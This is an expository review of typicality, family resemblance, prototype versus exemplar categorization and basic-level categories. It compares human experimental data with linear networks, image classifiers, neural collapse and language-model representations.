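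The network is linear because it omits the nonlinear function *f*. Its hidden layer therefore doesn't expand what it can compute, but the network still forms representations there and learns differently from a network with a single layer. The weights from the hidden layer to the features follow the delta rule. The weights into the hidden layer change in response to the same errors, which are passed back through the later weights.

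What such a network learns depends on the table of items and features. Singular value decomposition is a way of rewriting any table as a sum of simple patterns, or modes. Each mode consists of one number for every item, one number for every feature, and a strength:

entry in the table = sum over modes of (strength × item's number × feature's number)

The first mode is the single pattern that comes closest to the whole table, the second comes closest to what is left over, and so on. In a four-item example from Saxe and colleagues, one mode has positive numbers for the canary and the salmon, negative numbers for the oak and the rose, and a positive number for "can move". This mode separates animals from plants, although the table contains no such labels.

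If training starts from very small weights and the inputs for different items are uncorrelated, the network builds up the modes of the table, strongest first. Each mode becomes an axis in the hidden layer, and an item's position on that axis is proportional to its number in the mode. Saxe and colleagues define the item's typicality as that number. The feature numbers form the prototype. When features are simply present or absent, coded 1 or 0, the two are connected by a pair of equations:

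typicality of an item = sum of the weights of its features / strength

weight of a feature = sum of the typicalities of the items that have it / strength

An item is typical if it has the prototype's important features, and a feature is important if typical items have it. The table of items and features determines these two interdependent quantities together. Older measures of typicality usually required someone to choose the category's members or its important features first. In one demonstration, a linear network learned a table of 1,000 items and 1,600 features in which three groups were hidden among random entries. Members of a group tended to share certain features, but no single feature was common to all of them. The three groups formed separate clusters in the hidden layer, although the network was trained without category labels.

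The relevant mode also contributes more to the network's output for a feature when the item is more typical. Saxe and colleagues connect this with the finding that people confirm category membership faster for typical items. Because the network has no reaction times, the connection requires the extra assumption that a larger output means a faster response.

### The four items AB, BC, CD and DE

Rosch and Mervis illustrate family resemblance with four items, AB, BC, CD and DE. Attributes A and E each occur in one item, and B, C and D each occur in two. An item's family resemblance score is the sum of these counts for its attributes, so AB scores 1 + 2 = 3, BC scores 2 + 2 = 4, CD scores 4 and DE scores 3.

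To find the network's typicalities, one can start by giving each of the four items a typicality of 1. Each feature's weight is then the number of items that have it, and each item's new typicality is the sum of its features' weights. The new typicalities give new feature weights, and the calculation repeats. The strength only changes the scale, so it can be left until the end.

| Round | AB | BC | CD | DE | BC divided by AB |
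|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 10 | 15 | 15 | 10 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 35 | 55 | 55 | 35 | 1.57 |
| Many, rescaled | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 1.62 |

The last row is the leading mode, scaled so that the squares of its four numbers sum to 1. Its strength is 1.90, and its feature weights are about 0.20 for A, 0.51 for B, 0.63 for C, 0.51 for D and 0.20 for E. These numbers satisfy both equations. For example, the typicality of BC is (0.51 + 0.63)/1.90 = 0.60, and the weight of B is (0.37 + 0.60)/1.90 = 0.51.

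The first round gives exactly Rosch and Mervis's scores. Their method counts how many members have a feature, whereas the network's final values also reflect how typical those members are, so C ends up with a greater weight than B, although each occurs in two items.

The agreement shows that a network can develop something like family resemblance just by learning to predict features, without labels or a built-in notion of typicality. It gives no evidence about how people make their judgments. The example is also easy, because almost any sensible measure of overlap would rank the two middle items above the two end ones.

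In other cases the two measures differ. Suppose a category has two members with the same four features, and three members that share two other features. The family resemblance scores differ modestly, at 4 × 2 = 8 for each of the first two members and 2 × 3 = 6 for each of the others. In the leading mode, the first two each have a typicality of 0.71 and the other three have zero, because the groups share no features. The network represents the second group in a separate mode. People who know the category's name might still treat all five as reasonable members.

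An item also has a different typicality in every mode. The second mode of the four-item table has a strength of 1.62 and typicalities of 0.60, 0.37, −0.37 and −0.60, so it separates AB and BC from CD and DE. AB and DE are the most typical of their halves. Feature C has a weight of zero because both halves contain it, and having C makes BC less typical of its half than AB. This resembles the finding that chairs seem less typical when they share features with sofas. A researcher comparing a network with people therefore has to know which mode corresponds to the category that people are judging.

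### Typicality in photographs

An image classifier has no table of features, so researchers need another way to get a typicality rating from it. In *Deep Neural Networks Predict Category Typicality Ratings for Images*, Lake, Zaremba and colleagues (2015) used the strength of the network's response for the correct category. A picture that produces a high score for "banana" counts as a typical banana. They measured the response as either the raw score or the softmax probability, which is lower when the picture also scores highly for other categories.

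In laboratory studies, people who learn to assign labels form weaker prototypes than people who learn to predict missing features. These networks had learned only to assign labels, so there was some reason to expect them to fail. The researchers chose eight ImageNet categories, including bananas, pillows and teapots, and found 16 new pictures of each. Thirty people rated the pictures for typicality, using the instructions from Rosch and Mervis.

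The average rank correlation with human ratings was 0.67 for two of the convolutional networks, OverFeat and AlexNet, and 0.63 for a third, GoogLeNet. Averaging the three networks' predictions raised it to 0.71. The correlation between two random halves of the participants was 0.92, so the networks left much of the variation in the ratings unexplained. An older type of classifier, based on hand-designed image features, reached only 0.28.

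The correlations behind these averages varied widely between categories. For bananas the three networks' correlations were between 0.73 and 0.82, but for teapots they were 0.38, 0.21 and 0.07. With 16 pictures, a correlation must reach about 0.5 to be clearly distinguishable from chance. Allowing for competition from other categories made little difference, since probabilities did about as well as raw scores. This is a weak test of the contrast effect, however, because training on labels already teaches a network to separate each category from the others.

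Lake and colleagues also tested where typicality appears inside OverFeat and AlexNet. At each layer, they averaged the representations of a category's 1,300 training pictures and measured how close each new picture came to that average. This closeness matched people's typicality ratings better from layer to layer, and at the top layer it matched them as well as the category scores did. Averages of simple features predicted the ratings poorly, even with many examples. Better classification did not guarantee a better match, since GoogLeNet was the most accurate of the three classifiers but its correlation with people's ratings was no higher.

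*From Pixels to Human Typicality Judgments* (Inbar and Golan, 2025) later tested models on far more categories. It kept 785 categories from data in which people saw five pictures from one category and chose the most and the least typical. The 15 models combined five vision networks with three ways of measuring how well a picture fits a category. The best model predicted both choices correctly 15.3% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing and 32.75% for predictions from other people's choices. Its accuracy was therefore a little over a third of the way from guessing to human agreement.

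That result isn't directly comparable with the correlation of 0.67 because the tasks differ. Lake and colleagues averaged 30 people's ratings, which removes individual disagreements, and they chose pictures that varied as widely as possible. Inbar and Golan had to predict individual choices among five pictures that might all be fairly typical. Together the results suggest that image classifiers capture the broad difference between good and poor examples better than finer preferences.

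Some researchers doubt that the category score is the right measure. Vidal Pino, Nascimento and Campos (2021), in *Introducing the structural bases of typicality effects in deep learning*, propose a computational prototype model based on distance instead:

distance = sum over features of |weight| × |feature value − prototype value|

The features are the values in the network's last layer before the category scores, and the weights are those the network uses to calculate the category's score. The prototype value of a feature is its average over typical members only. Pictures at a smaller distance from the prototype are more typical.

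A picture's score can rise as it gets further from the prototype, because a weighted sum keeps increasing with any positively weighted feature. Suppose a category has one feature, with a weight of 1 and a prototype value of 2. A picture with a value of 4 scores higher than one with a value of 2, although the second matches the prototype exactly. In ImageNet categories, Vidal Pino and colleagues found only weak correlations between score and distance from the prototype, from −0.3 to 0.3. They report that pictures with equal scores could differ greatly in how typical they looked, while pictures looked less typical as distance increased.

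They had no human ratings and judged typicality by looking at the pictures, so the support for their measure is mostly visual. They had to choose "typical" members before calculating a prototype, and they chose pictures that the network assigned to the category with a probability of at least 98%. The prototype therefore depends on the network's confidence, which comes from the score they criticize. A classifier built on their distance was more accurate than the ordinary version on one set of small photographs (73.4% against 69.5%), but labelling accuracy is not evidence about human typicality. The correlations from Lake and colleagues are better evidence because they compare a network with people.

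### Typicality in language models

Tests of what language models produce have given different results from tests of their internal representations. Lupyan notes that some large models reproduce human typicality ratings when asked for them. Earlier tests of outputs also found some effect of typicality. In *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*, Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021) found that typicality moderately influenced models' judgments of statements, such as those placing an item in a category, and their inferences about categories. *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* (2023) reports experiments that changed only the item in a sentence and recorded the probability of the category word. That probability rose with human typicality in nearly all categories.

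Representations match people less well. *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?* (2024) describes an early study of word2vec, which gives each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words around it. Word2vec's average correlation with human typicality over 16 categories was only 0.29.

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) made a much larger comparison in *From Tokens to Thoughts*. They combined three sets of human data from the 1970s, two of them by Rosch, into a collection of 1,049 items in 34 categories, and examined more than 40 models with up to 72 billion weights. They did not include closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, because the method requires access to a model's representations.

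One test grouped the items by their representations, to see whether birds ended up with birds and furniture with furniture. Agreement with the human categories averaged about 0.55 at each model's best layer, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models therefore recovered much of the human categorization.

The researchers measured how close each model's representation of an item's name, such as "robin", was to its representation of the category's name, such as "bird", and compared the results with human typicality ratings. For BERT, a fairly small model that uses the words on both sides of a gap, the correlation with those ratings was 0.38. For most models that predict the next word, as current chatbots do, it was below 0.15 in their initial word representations. The correlation was generally even weaker in the layers that separated the categories best.

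Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress categories more than people do and lose differences between members. They support this with a measure that adds the information needed to identify a cluster's members to the spread of items within clusters. A lower total counts as more efficient, and clusters derived from the models' representations had lower totals than human categories. But the clustering procedure works by reducing the spread within clusters, which gave its clusters an advantage over categories that people developed for other purposes.

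The typicality test also has a weakness, because it compares each item with its category's name, whereas Rosch and Mervis compared each item with the other members of its category. The words "robin" and "bird" may have different representations because writers use them in different kinds of sentences. A test closer to theirs would compare "robin" with "sparrow", "hawk" and "penguin". The low correlations show that typicality is hard to infer from the distance between two words' representations, but the model may still represent it in another form and use it to produce an answer.

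Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tried a measure closer to comparing lists of features. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a representation as a much longer list in which only a few entries are active at a time. Researchers can often interpret single entries as recognizable features. The similarity of two words was the number of entries active for both divided by the number active for at least one. If "robin" had 40 active entries, "bird" had 50, and they shared 30, the similarity would be 30/60 = 0.5.

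This did not help. In most categories, an item's similarity to the category's name was essentially uncorrelated with how typical people consider the item. Because items were again compared with the category's name, this did not test whether the most typical birds share the most active entries with other birds. Grouping items by their active entries recovered human categories no better than grouping them by the original representations. The main results come from a very small model, Gemma 3 with 270 million weights.

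A further experiment suggests why the entries may be poor substitutes for the features that students list. Bolik and colleagues put up to five adjectives before each of 200 nouns and checked which entries remained active for the noun. The set of active entries changed in ways that did not match people's sense of how much the meaning had changed. Since a yellow shovel is still a shovel, one might have expected the entries for "shovel" to stay active and others to join them. Counting shared features works only if an item's features stay much the same from one description to the next.

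People tend to recall typical members of a category more often, so naming is another indication of typicality. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compares the answers of 105 language models with data on the first member of a category that people name. In the 14 categories with full human data, the models' most common answer received 75% of their votes, while people's most common answer received 34% of theirs. The two matched in only five categories. Although 92% of the models' votes were for answers that some person had also given, the models left out many common human choices. For example, 14% of people name an orange first when asked for a fruit, compared with 3 of 828 model answers. However, a model that never answers "orange" might still rate oranges as very typical fruit.

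### Ideals and frequency

Shared features only partly explain typicality. In 1985 the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou argued that it also depends on how close an item comes to an ideal (the quality that best serves the category's purpose) and how often people have encountered the item as a member of that category.

The objection is strongest for categories that people form to meet a goal, such as foods to eat on a diet. The ideal diet food has no calories, so celery is a better example than a food with average calories for the category, even if that food resembles more of the other members. Barsalou found that similarity to the average member helped to predict typicality in ordinary categories such as fruit, but not in goal-based ones, where closeness to the ideal and frequency helped to predict it instead.

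Rosch and Mervis had accepted that family resemblance was not the only influence on typicality, though they cite an unpublished study in which the frequency of items did not correlate with their typicality. That study concerned word frequency, among other things, whereas Barsalou meant how often people think of an item as an example of its category. Chickens, for instance, are familiar animals, but people may seldom think of them as examples of birds.

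In the experiment by Lake and colleagues, people gave the highest ratings to yellow bananas without spots, although most real bananas have some blemishes. OverFeat rated a spotted banana and a greenish plantain about as highly as the perfect ones. People also favoured standard white envelopes more strongly than the network did. The researchers suggest that people's preference for ideal examples may not come from visual experience alone, since a network that learns from photographs is not trained to judge whether a banana is good to eat. They noticed these patterns after seeing the results, and in only a few categories, so the explanation still needs a planned test.

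Frequency may have affected OverFeat's typicality ratings for pillows. People considered rectangular bed pillows more typical than decorative couch pillows, while OverFeat rated them the other way around. The ImageNet training pictures contained surprisingly few bed pillows. If frequency explains the difference, people and the network were both influenced by the kind of pillow they had seen most often, which was different for each.

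The linear network can partly account for ideals, because Saxe and colleagues treat the items at the far end of an axis as the most typical, rather than those in the middle of the category. If a network learned about many foods and one of its modes ran from low to high calories, celery would lie near one end and be highly typical of the low-calorie group. But the network would have to learn that distinction from the features of the foods, whereas a person can make up a category for a new goal in a moment.

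Goal-based categories would be a harder test of whether networks judge typicality as people do. Shani et al. and Bolik et al. used ordinary categories such as birds and furniture, and the image studies used everyday objects. In those categories, an item can be close to the ideal, common and similar to other members at once, so it is difficult to tell which of these a model's ratings depend on. A category such as "foods to eat on a diet" would separate these influences, because the food with the fewest calories need not be the most common or the most similar to the others.

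## Comparing a new item with an average or with remembered cases

We can classify an item by measuring how well it fits each category and choosing the best fit. Psychologists disagree about what people compare the item with. In prototype models, people compare it with an average for each category, and in exemplar models, they compare it with every stored member.

### Two rules that can disagree

The prototype rule picks the category whose average is nearest to the new item. The exemplar rule, as in the generalized context model, favours the category whose stored members have the greatest total similarity to the item. Both rules can give probabilities if similarity is defined as *e*^(−distance) and the prototype rule treats each average as its category's only exemplar.

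The two rules usually agree when each category forms one compact cluster, but they can disagree when a category forms two. Suppose category A has members that are 1, 2, 10 and 11 cm long, and category B has members of 7, 8, 8 and 9 cm. The averages are 6 cm for A and 8 cm for B.

| New item | Probability of A under the prototype rule | Probability of A under the exemplar rule |
|---|---|---|
| 6 cm | 0.88 | 0.07 |
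| 10 cm | 0.12 | 0.67 |

The 6 cm item matches A's average, but the nearest member of B is 1 cm away, compared with 4 cm for the nearest members of A. The 10 cm item is as long as one member of A, but the prototype rule assigns it to B.

A compromise is to store one prototype per cluster, as some models described in *Rapid runtime learning by curating small datasets of high-quality items* do. If A has prototypes at 1.5 and 10.5 cm, the nearest-prototype rule chooses the same categories as the exemplar rule for both items.

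A neural network can also keep a single average for each category and change the representation. Its hidden layers could compute a feature that is close to 1 for lengths between 5 and 9.5 cm and close to 0 otherwise. On that feature, the members of A form one cluster and the members of B another, so the nearest average gives the right answer for the 10 cm item. Whether a prototype rule is good enough therefore depends on the representation it uses.

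Laboratory experiments with simple artificial items have mostly, but not always, favoured exemplar models of human categorization. In *Successful generalization of conceptual knowledge after training to remember specific events*, a prototype model best fitted the answers of 41 of 71 people, and an exemplar model best fitted those of 14. The researchers had expected more people to rely on specific cases.

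### When a last layer follows the prototype rule

The last layer of a classifier computes weighted sums, not distances, but the two are closely related. Let *h* be the network's representation of an item and *μ* the average representation of a category. Then

squared distance = |*h*|² − 2(*μ* · *h*) + |*μ*|²

where *μ* · *h* means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. The term |*h*|² is the same for every category, so it cannot affect which one is nearest. The nearest average belongs to the category with the largest value of

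*μ* · *h* − |*μ*|²/2

Under the prototype rule, a category's score is a weighted sum plus a bias. A last layer exactly follows this rule if its weights for each category are the category's average, *μ*, and its bias is −|*μ*|²/2. The design of an ordinary classifier doesn't require these values, since training can produce any weights that lower the loss.

The algebra also explains the problem Vidal Pino and colleagues raised, that a picture's category score can rise as the picture moves away from the prototype. Dropping |*h*|² doesn't change which category is chosen, but the remaining score no longer measures closeness to the prototype.

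### Neural collapse

Ordinary training can nevertheless bring a network close to the prototype rule. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three kinds of convolutional network on seven collections of images. They continued training after the networks had classified almost every training image correctly. The loss can still fall at that stage, because the probabilities of the correct labels are below 1. The researchers observed four changes, which they call neural collapse:

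1. The representations of training images in the same category move towards their average, so the variation within the category shrinks towards zero.
2. The category averages spread out evenly around their common centre. They approach equal distances from it and equal angles to one another, and the angles are as wide as possible. Three categories end up 120 degrees apart, and ten categories about 96 degrees apart.
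3. The last layer's weights for each category line up with that category's average.
4. The network's choice approaches the category with the nearest average.

Papyan and colleagues prove that the first two changes lead to the other two if the last layer is the best one for the representations it receives. Evenly spaced averages are equally far from the centre, so the classes need no separate biases, and the class with the largest weighted sum is the one with the nearest average.

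One theory of why collapse happens models the representation of each training image as a list of numbers that training can adjust freely. *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020) shows that fully collapsed arrangements are among those with the lowest possible loss in this model. The loss depends only on the labels, so preserving differences between two pictures of birds does not lower it. But the model has no representations for new images, so it cannot predict how a network will represent them.

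Complete collapse would remove typicality from the last layer. A robin and a penguin both labeled "bird" would have the same representation, and a cat would be no closer to a dog than to a truck.

In practice, new images do not collapse in this way. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) measured the ratio of the spread within categories to the spread between them. The ratio often fell close to zero for training images, but it stayed well above zero for test images on every dataset they tried.

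This is compatible with another result from Papyan and colleagues, who found that networks increasingly assigned test images to the category with the nearest training average. An image can be nearest to the bird average without lying on it, so the prototype rule can describe a network's decisions about new images even while their representations vary. That variation leaves room for the differences in typicality that Lake and colleagues measured.

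Collapse can also destroy useful information. Hui and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to sort ten kinds of image into two groups of five. If every image in a group had the same representation, no later classifier could tell the five kinds apart, and its accuracy on the original ten could not exceed 20%. In an experiment, they trained a network to distinguish animals from objects and then retrained it on eight specific categories. The more the representations of its training images had collapsed in the first stage, the less accurate the network was after the second.

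The benefits of collapse for accuracy are uncertain. Papyan and colleagues report that test accuracy rose by a median of 0.35 percentage points after the networks had learned the training set, but on ImageNet it fell for two of the three networks, from 65.4% to 64.5% and from 65.0% to 62.4%. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025) shows that a network can generalize well without any collapse. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) reports that standard training does not reliably reach full collapse.

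Equal spacing also becomes impossible when the number of categories exceeds the number of dimensions in the representation by more than one, as *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (2026) explains. Language models far exceed this limit because they treat every word or word fragment in their vocabulary as a category.

In *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023) studied such a case by training a network on 100 image categories with only 10 dimensions in its last representation. The training images still collapsed towards their category averages, and the last layer's weights lined up with those averages. But some categories had to be closer together than others, and similar ones, such as cats and dogs, tended to become neighbours. Forcing a different arrangement made the network perform worse. The researchers also replaced trained last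 layers with category averages and got comparable accuracy. Their networks gave every representation and every set of weights the same length, which makes it easier for a last layer to follow the prototype rule.

### Networks with the prototype rule built in

In 2017 Jake Snell, Kevin Swersky and Richard Zemel introduced prototypical networks, which are designed to classify a new item by comparing it with the average of each category. Given a few labelled examples of each new category, the network averages their representations. It then uses softmax to convert a new item's squared distances from these averages into probabilities.

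Training consists of many small tasks with different categories. The network has no last-layer weights to learn, so gradient descent trains only the representation. Adding a category later requires only a new average. When a category has a single example, that example is also the average, so the prototype and exemplar rules are the same.

### Evidence of remembered cases

Networks also learn about individual examples. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that standard image classifiers can learn randomly assigned labels. Pictures with the same random label have nothing relevant in common, so the network has to learn them one by one.

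Memorization can help with real labels too. Vitaly Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang (2020) measured how much more likely a network was to label a training picture correctly if it had trained on that picture. Removing the pictures with the largest difference from the training set reduced accuracy on new pictures more than removing the same number at random. They argue that many categories contain rare subtypes, and that a memorized example of a subtype helps the network recognize another one. Remembering the 10 cm member of category A would help in the same way with a new item of 10.2 cm.

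This memorization has effects similar to exemplar comparison, but an ordinary classifier keeps no list of training pictures to compare with new ones. It may also take place in earlier layers, which can move an unusual picture close to its category's average. A network can therefore memorize cases and still have a last layer that follows the prototype rule.

A language model that learns from examples in its prompt is closer to an exemplar model, because the examples remain available when the new item arrives. Transformers compare items in their input through an operation called attention (which is different from the psychologists' selective attention):

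output = sum of (*e*^(*q* · *k*) × value) / sum of *e*^(*q* · *k*)

Here *q* is a list of numbers for the new item, and each earlier example has its own list *k* and a value. If all the lists have the same Euclidean length, *q* · *k* increases as the squared distance between *q* and *k* decreases. If the values also encode the examples' labels, the formula becomes an exemplar rule in which similarity falls exponentially with squared distance.

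A transformer performs many such operations, and training determines what each one computes, so the model may not use any of them this way. In 2022 Stephanie Chan and colleagues found that small transformers generalized from examples in their input largely by similarity, but relied more on rules when they used information stored in their weights. Language models trained on ordinary text relied more on rules even when generalizing from examples in the prompt, and larger models did so more strongly.

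### Predicting how people classify photographs

Researchers have also used networks' representations to test which rule better predicts people's choices. Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks*, collected 511,400 judgments from 2,570 people, who sorted 10,000 photographs into ten categories such as cat, dog, ship and truck. The photographs came from a standard test set, and about 50 people classified each one. Some were ambiguous because they were only 32 pixels wide before enlargement. People most often confused cats with dogs, deer with horses, and cars with trucks.

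The models differed in what they compared a photograph with and in how many weights the researchers fitted to people's choices.

| Model | Compares a photograph with | Fitted weights on dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Classic prototype | The category average | None |
| Linear prototype | The category average | One per dimension |
| Quadratic prototype | The category average | One per dimension for each category |
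| Exemplar | Every stored member | None, or one per dimension |

Battleday and colleagues tested these models on five kinds of representation and found that the choice of representation affected predictions much more than the choice of model. The models predicted poorly from raw pixels, hand-designed features or a network trained without labels, and much better from AlexNet and DenseNet, two convolutional networks trained on labels.

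The linear and quadratic prototype models did about as well as the exemplar model. The best prototype model was also 2 percentage points better than the exemplar model at predicting people's second most common answer, and 3 points better than the network's own probabilities. The researchers concluded in their 2019 preprint that prototype models outperformed exemplar models, but in the published paper they claim only comparable performance.

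The prototypes succeeded partly because AlexNet and DenseNet had learned to arrange photographs so that a last layer could separate the categories with flat boundaries, an arrangement that suits prototypes. This cannot be the whole explanation, because prototype and exemplar models also did about equally well on raw pixels and hand-designed features.

The number of dimensions also matters. In simulations with complicated categories and few dimensions, exemplar models gained an advantage over prototype models as the number of examples grew. With many dimensions the advantage disappeared, because there are many more ways to separate groups of points with a flat boundary. Most laboratory experiments use items with only a few dimensions, which may be why their results have favoured exemplar models.

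The quadratic model is hard to compare fairly with the exemplar model because it has ten times as many weights, which make it more flexible. The linear model is a better comparison because it has about as many weights as the exemplar model. But the results do not establish that people store averages, because nobody knows which cats and trucks the participants had seen before, and the photographs in the exemplar model are only a substitute for their memories.

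### Reweighting a network's features

The classic prototype model did worse than the versions with fitted weights, which suggests that networks represent useful features but give them different importance from people. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, had tested this idea on judgments of similarity. They collected ten ratings for every pair of images within six sets of 120, and modelled the ratings as

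similarity = sum over features of (weight × value in first image × value in second image)

With all the weights equal, this measures similarity in the original representation. The researchers then fitted the weights to people's ratings, with a penalty on large weights. The table shows the share of the variation in ratings that the best network explained in four of the sets.

| Images | Reliability of human ratings | Original features | Reweighted, new images | Reweighted, new pairs |
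|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Fruits | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Automobiles | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Animals | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.84 |

The figures for new pairs overstate how well the method works, because both images in a "new" pair can have appeared in other pairs during fitting. When the images themselves were new, the improvement was smaller, especially for automobiles. Weights fitted to one kind of object also transferred poorly to others. With weights fitted to animals, the network explained only 2% of the variation for furniture, less than with its original features.

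Peterson and colleagues compare the weights to selective attention, since people may attend to different features when judging fruit than when judging furniture. In a second experiment, they used the features to sort new images into categories. People learned the categories based on the reweighted features more easily, so the weights captured something beyond the original ratings.

In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and several other models rate the similarity of all 64,620 pairs of 360 rock photographs on a scale from 1 to 9, instead of reading the models' internal features. They then used a standard procedure to place the rocks in an eight-dimensional space, with similar rocks close together. GPT-4o's dimensions matched human ones well for lightness (a correlation of 0.93) and shininess (0.91), but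 poorly for red or green hue (0.32).

The researchers used these spaces in the generalized context model to predict how people who had learned ten categories of rock would classify 120 photographs. GPT-4o's space explained 89.5% of the variation in people's answers, compared with 83.5% for a space derived from human ratings and 55.0% for one from a ResNet-50. After the researchers added five more dimensions and attention weights, GPT-4o's space and the human one performed almost equally well (92.8% and 92.1%).

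Most pairs of rocks had only one or two human ratings, so the human space was very noisy. Sanders and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's ratings were simply less noisy, so the model need not perceive rocks in a more human way than people do. Sanders and colleagues tested only an exemplar model, so their results give no evidence against prototypes.

### The coin and the pizza

Prototype and exemplar models both assume that people classify by similarity. In 1989 the psychologist Lance Rips challenged this assumption by asking people to imagine a round object halfway in size between the largest quarter (a US coin) and the smallest pizza they could think of. *Similarity-Based Categorization and Fuzziness of Natural Categories* (Hampton, 1998) reports that, across all the pairs of categories in the study, people chose the more variable category, such as pizza, 63% of the time when they had to say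 what the object was. When they judged similarity, they chose the less variable category, such as quarter, 69% of the time. People seem to know that pizzas can vary in size while quarters cannot, and to use this knowledge when they classify.

Hampton replies that a prototype model can include variability. Each category can have its own threshold, so an object must be very similar to the prototype to count as a quarter but only roughly similar to count as a pizza. People can learn such thresholds from examples, without a theory of coins. The result may also be fragile, since Smith and Sloman (1994) found it only when people thought aloud as they classified.

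In another study by Rips, people read about a bird-like creature that hazardous chemicals turned into something that looked like an insect. They rated the result as more similar to an insect but more likely to be a bird. When the same change was a normal part of growing up, they rated the young creature as more similar to a bird but more likely to be an insect. Differences in variability cannot explain this, because only the cause of the change differed. Hampton accepts the result as apparent evidence against similarity, though he notes that each participant answered all three questions together, which may have encouraged different answers.

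He also argues that similarity can include hidden properties such as parentage and that people do not always treat these as decisive. When he told people about an animal that was born to two zebras but looked and behaved like a horse because of a special diet, only a third said it was really a zebra.

For everyday categories, similarity predicts membership well. Hampton analysed ratings of 482 items in 17 categories and found that typicality explained about 86% of the variation in how often people accepted an item as a member. The exceptions included sea mammals, which people accepted as fish less often than their typicality predicted.

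A classifier that uses only plain distance to each category's average ignores how much the category's members vary, as the coin and the pizza show. Suppose quarters average 2.4 cm across with a standard deviation of 0.1 cm, and pizzas average 30 cm with a standard deviation of 6 cm. An object 9 cm wide is 6.6 cm from the average quarter and 21 cm from the average pizza, so by plain distance it is closer to the quarter. Dividing each distance by the category's standard deviation makes it closer to the pizza, at 3.5 standard deviations against 66 for the quarter. The quadratic prototype model can make this kind of adjustment.

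A last layer that chooses the nearest average makes no such adjustment, but earlier layers can partly compensate by stretching small differences in size among coins and compressing large ones among pizzas. This does not help with the creature that the chemicals changed, because a photograph does not show its past.

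## Which level of a hierarchy is most informative

Prototype and exemplar models explain how people choose between categories such as "quarter" and "pizza". But "furniture", "chair" and "kitchen chair" can all be correct for the same object. Psychologists have tried to derive people's preference for the basic level, in this case "chair", from the features of the categories. A measure that succeeded could also predict which level should be easiest for a neural network.

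### Evidence for a preferred level

In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) compared three levels, such as "furniture", "chair" and "kitchen chair", in nine hierarchies of everyday things. They gave 200 students 75 seconds per name to list the object's features, and seven judges then corrected the lists. Another 200 students described the muscle movements they make when using each object. A movement counted as shared only if at least four of the 20 people given that name listed the same movement of the same body part at the same point in the same activity.

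The table gives the number of shared features and movements in the six hierarchies of fruit and artefacts. The basic and subordinate figures are averages over several categories.

| | Features, superordinate | Features, basic | Features, subordinate | Movements, superordinate | Movements, basic | Movements, subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musical instruments | 1 | 8.3 | 8.7 | 0 | 16.7 | 16.2 |
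| Fruit | 3 | 8.3 | 9.5 | 4 | 21.3 | 20.5 |
| Tools | 3 | 8.7 | 9.2 | 2 | 19.2 | 18.0 |
| Clothing | 2 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 2 | 19.0 | 19.2 |
| Furniture | 0 | 7.0 | 7.8 | 1 | 11.7 | 12.3 |
| Vehicles | 1 | 11.7 | 16.8 | 1 | 18.0 | 18.2 |

Both counts rise steeply from the superordinate to the basic level and then change little at the subordinate level, although vehicles gain about five more features there. For example, people can't describe how to sit on furniture in general, but they sit on kitchen chairs and living-room chairs in much the same way.

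The other three hierarchies were trees, fish and birds. Based on anthropologists' work, the researchers had expected "oak", "trout" and "cardinal" to be basic. But the students' lists had 14 features for "bird" and only two more for particular kinds of bird, so "bird" was basic, like "chair".

Lists of features might reflect how people talk about objects, so the researchers also compared shapes directly. They traced 64 photographs of 16 kinds of object, adjusted the outlines to equal size, and measured how much pairs overlapped. Objects of the same kind, such as two chairs, overlapped more than different members of the same superordinate category in 15 of 16 comparisons. Narrowing the category further, for example to two kitchen chairs, increased the overlap much less. When the researchers averaged two outlines of the same kind, students named the object correctly 78% of the time. When they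 averaged outlines of two different kinds, such as a chair and a bed, students identified the superordinate category no better than chance unless they could recognize one of the objects.

People also preferred the basic level when they named pictures, using it for 1,595 of 1,618 names. They rarely used more specific names, even when a packet of pictures contained two kinds of chair and "chair" could not tell them apart. Ignorance of superordinate names cannot explain the preference for the basic level, because another group made no mistakes when judging whether superordinate names were correct.

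Rosch and colleagues had 45 students hear a name, see a photograph half a second later, and press a key to show whether the two matched. When the name was correct, responses averaged 535 milliseconds for basic-level names, 591 for superordinate names and 659 for subordinate names.

### Total cue validity

Rosch and colleagues proposed that basic categories have the highest total cue validity:

total cue validity = sum over the category's features of P(category | feature)

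A superordinate category should have low total cue validity because its members share few features. A subordinate category should too, because it shares most of its features with neighbouring categories. Legs and a seat, for example, are poor evidence for a kitchen chair in particular, since other chairs have them too.

Gregory Murphy objected in 1982 that cue validity can never favour the basic level over the superordinate one. Every bird is also an animal, so P(animal | wings) cannot be lower than P(bird | wings). In the invented sample of 1,000 animals, these probabilities are 1.0 and 0.63.

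Rosch and colleagues anticipated this problem in a footnote, where they say that total cue validity is a sum and not a probability. For wings, feathers and eyes, the sum is 0.63 + 1.00 + 0.20 = 1.83 for "bird" and 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 for "animal". Adding the terms does not help by itself, because each term obeys Murphy's inequality and therefore the total does too.

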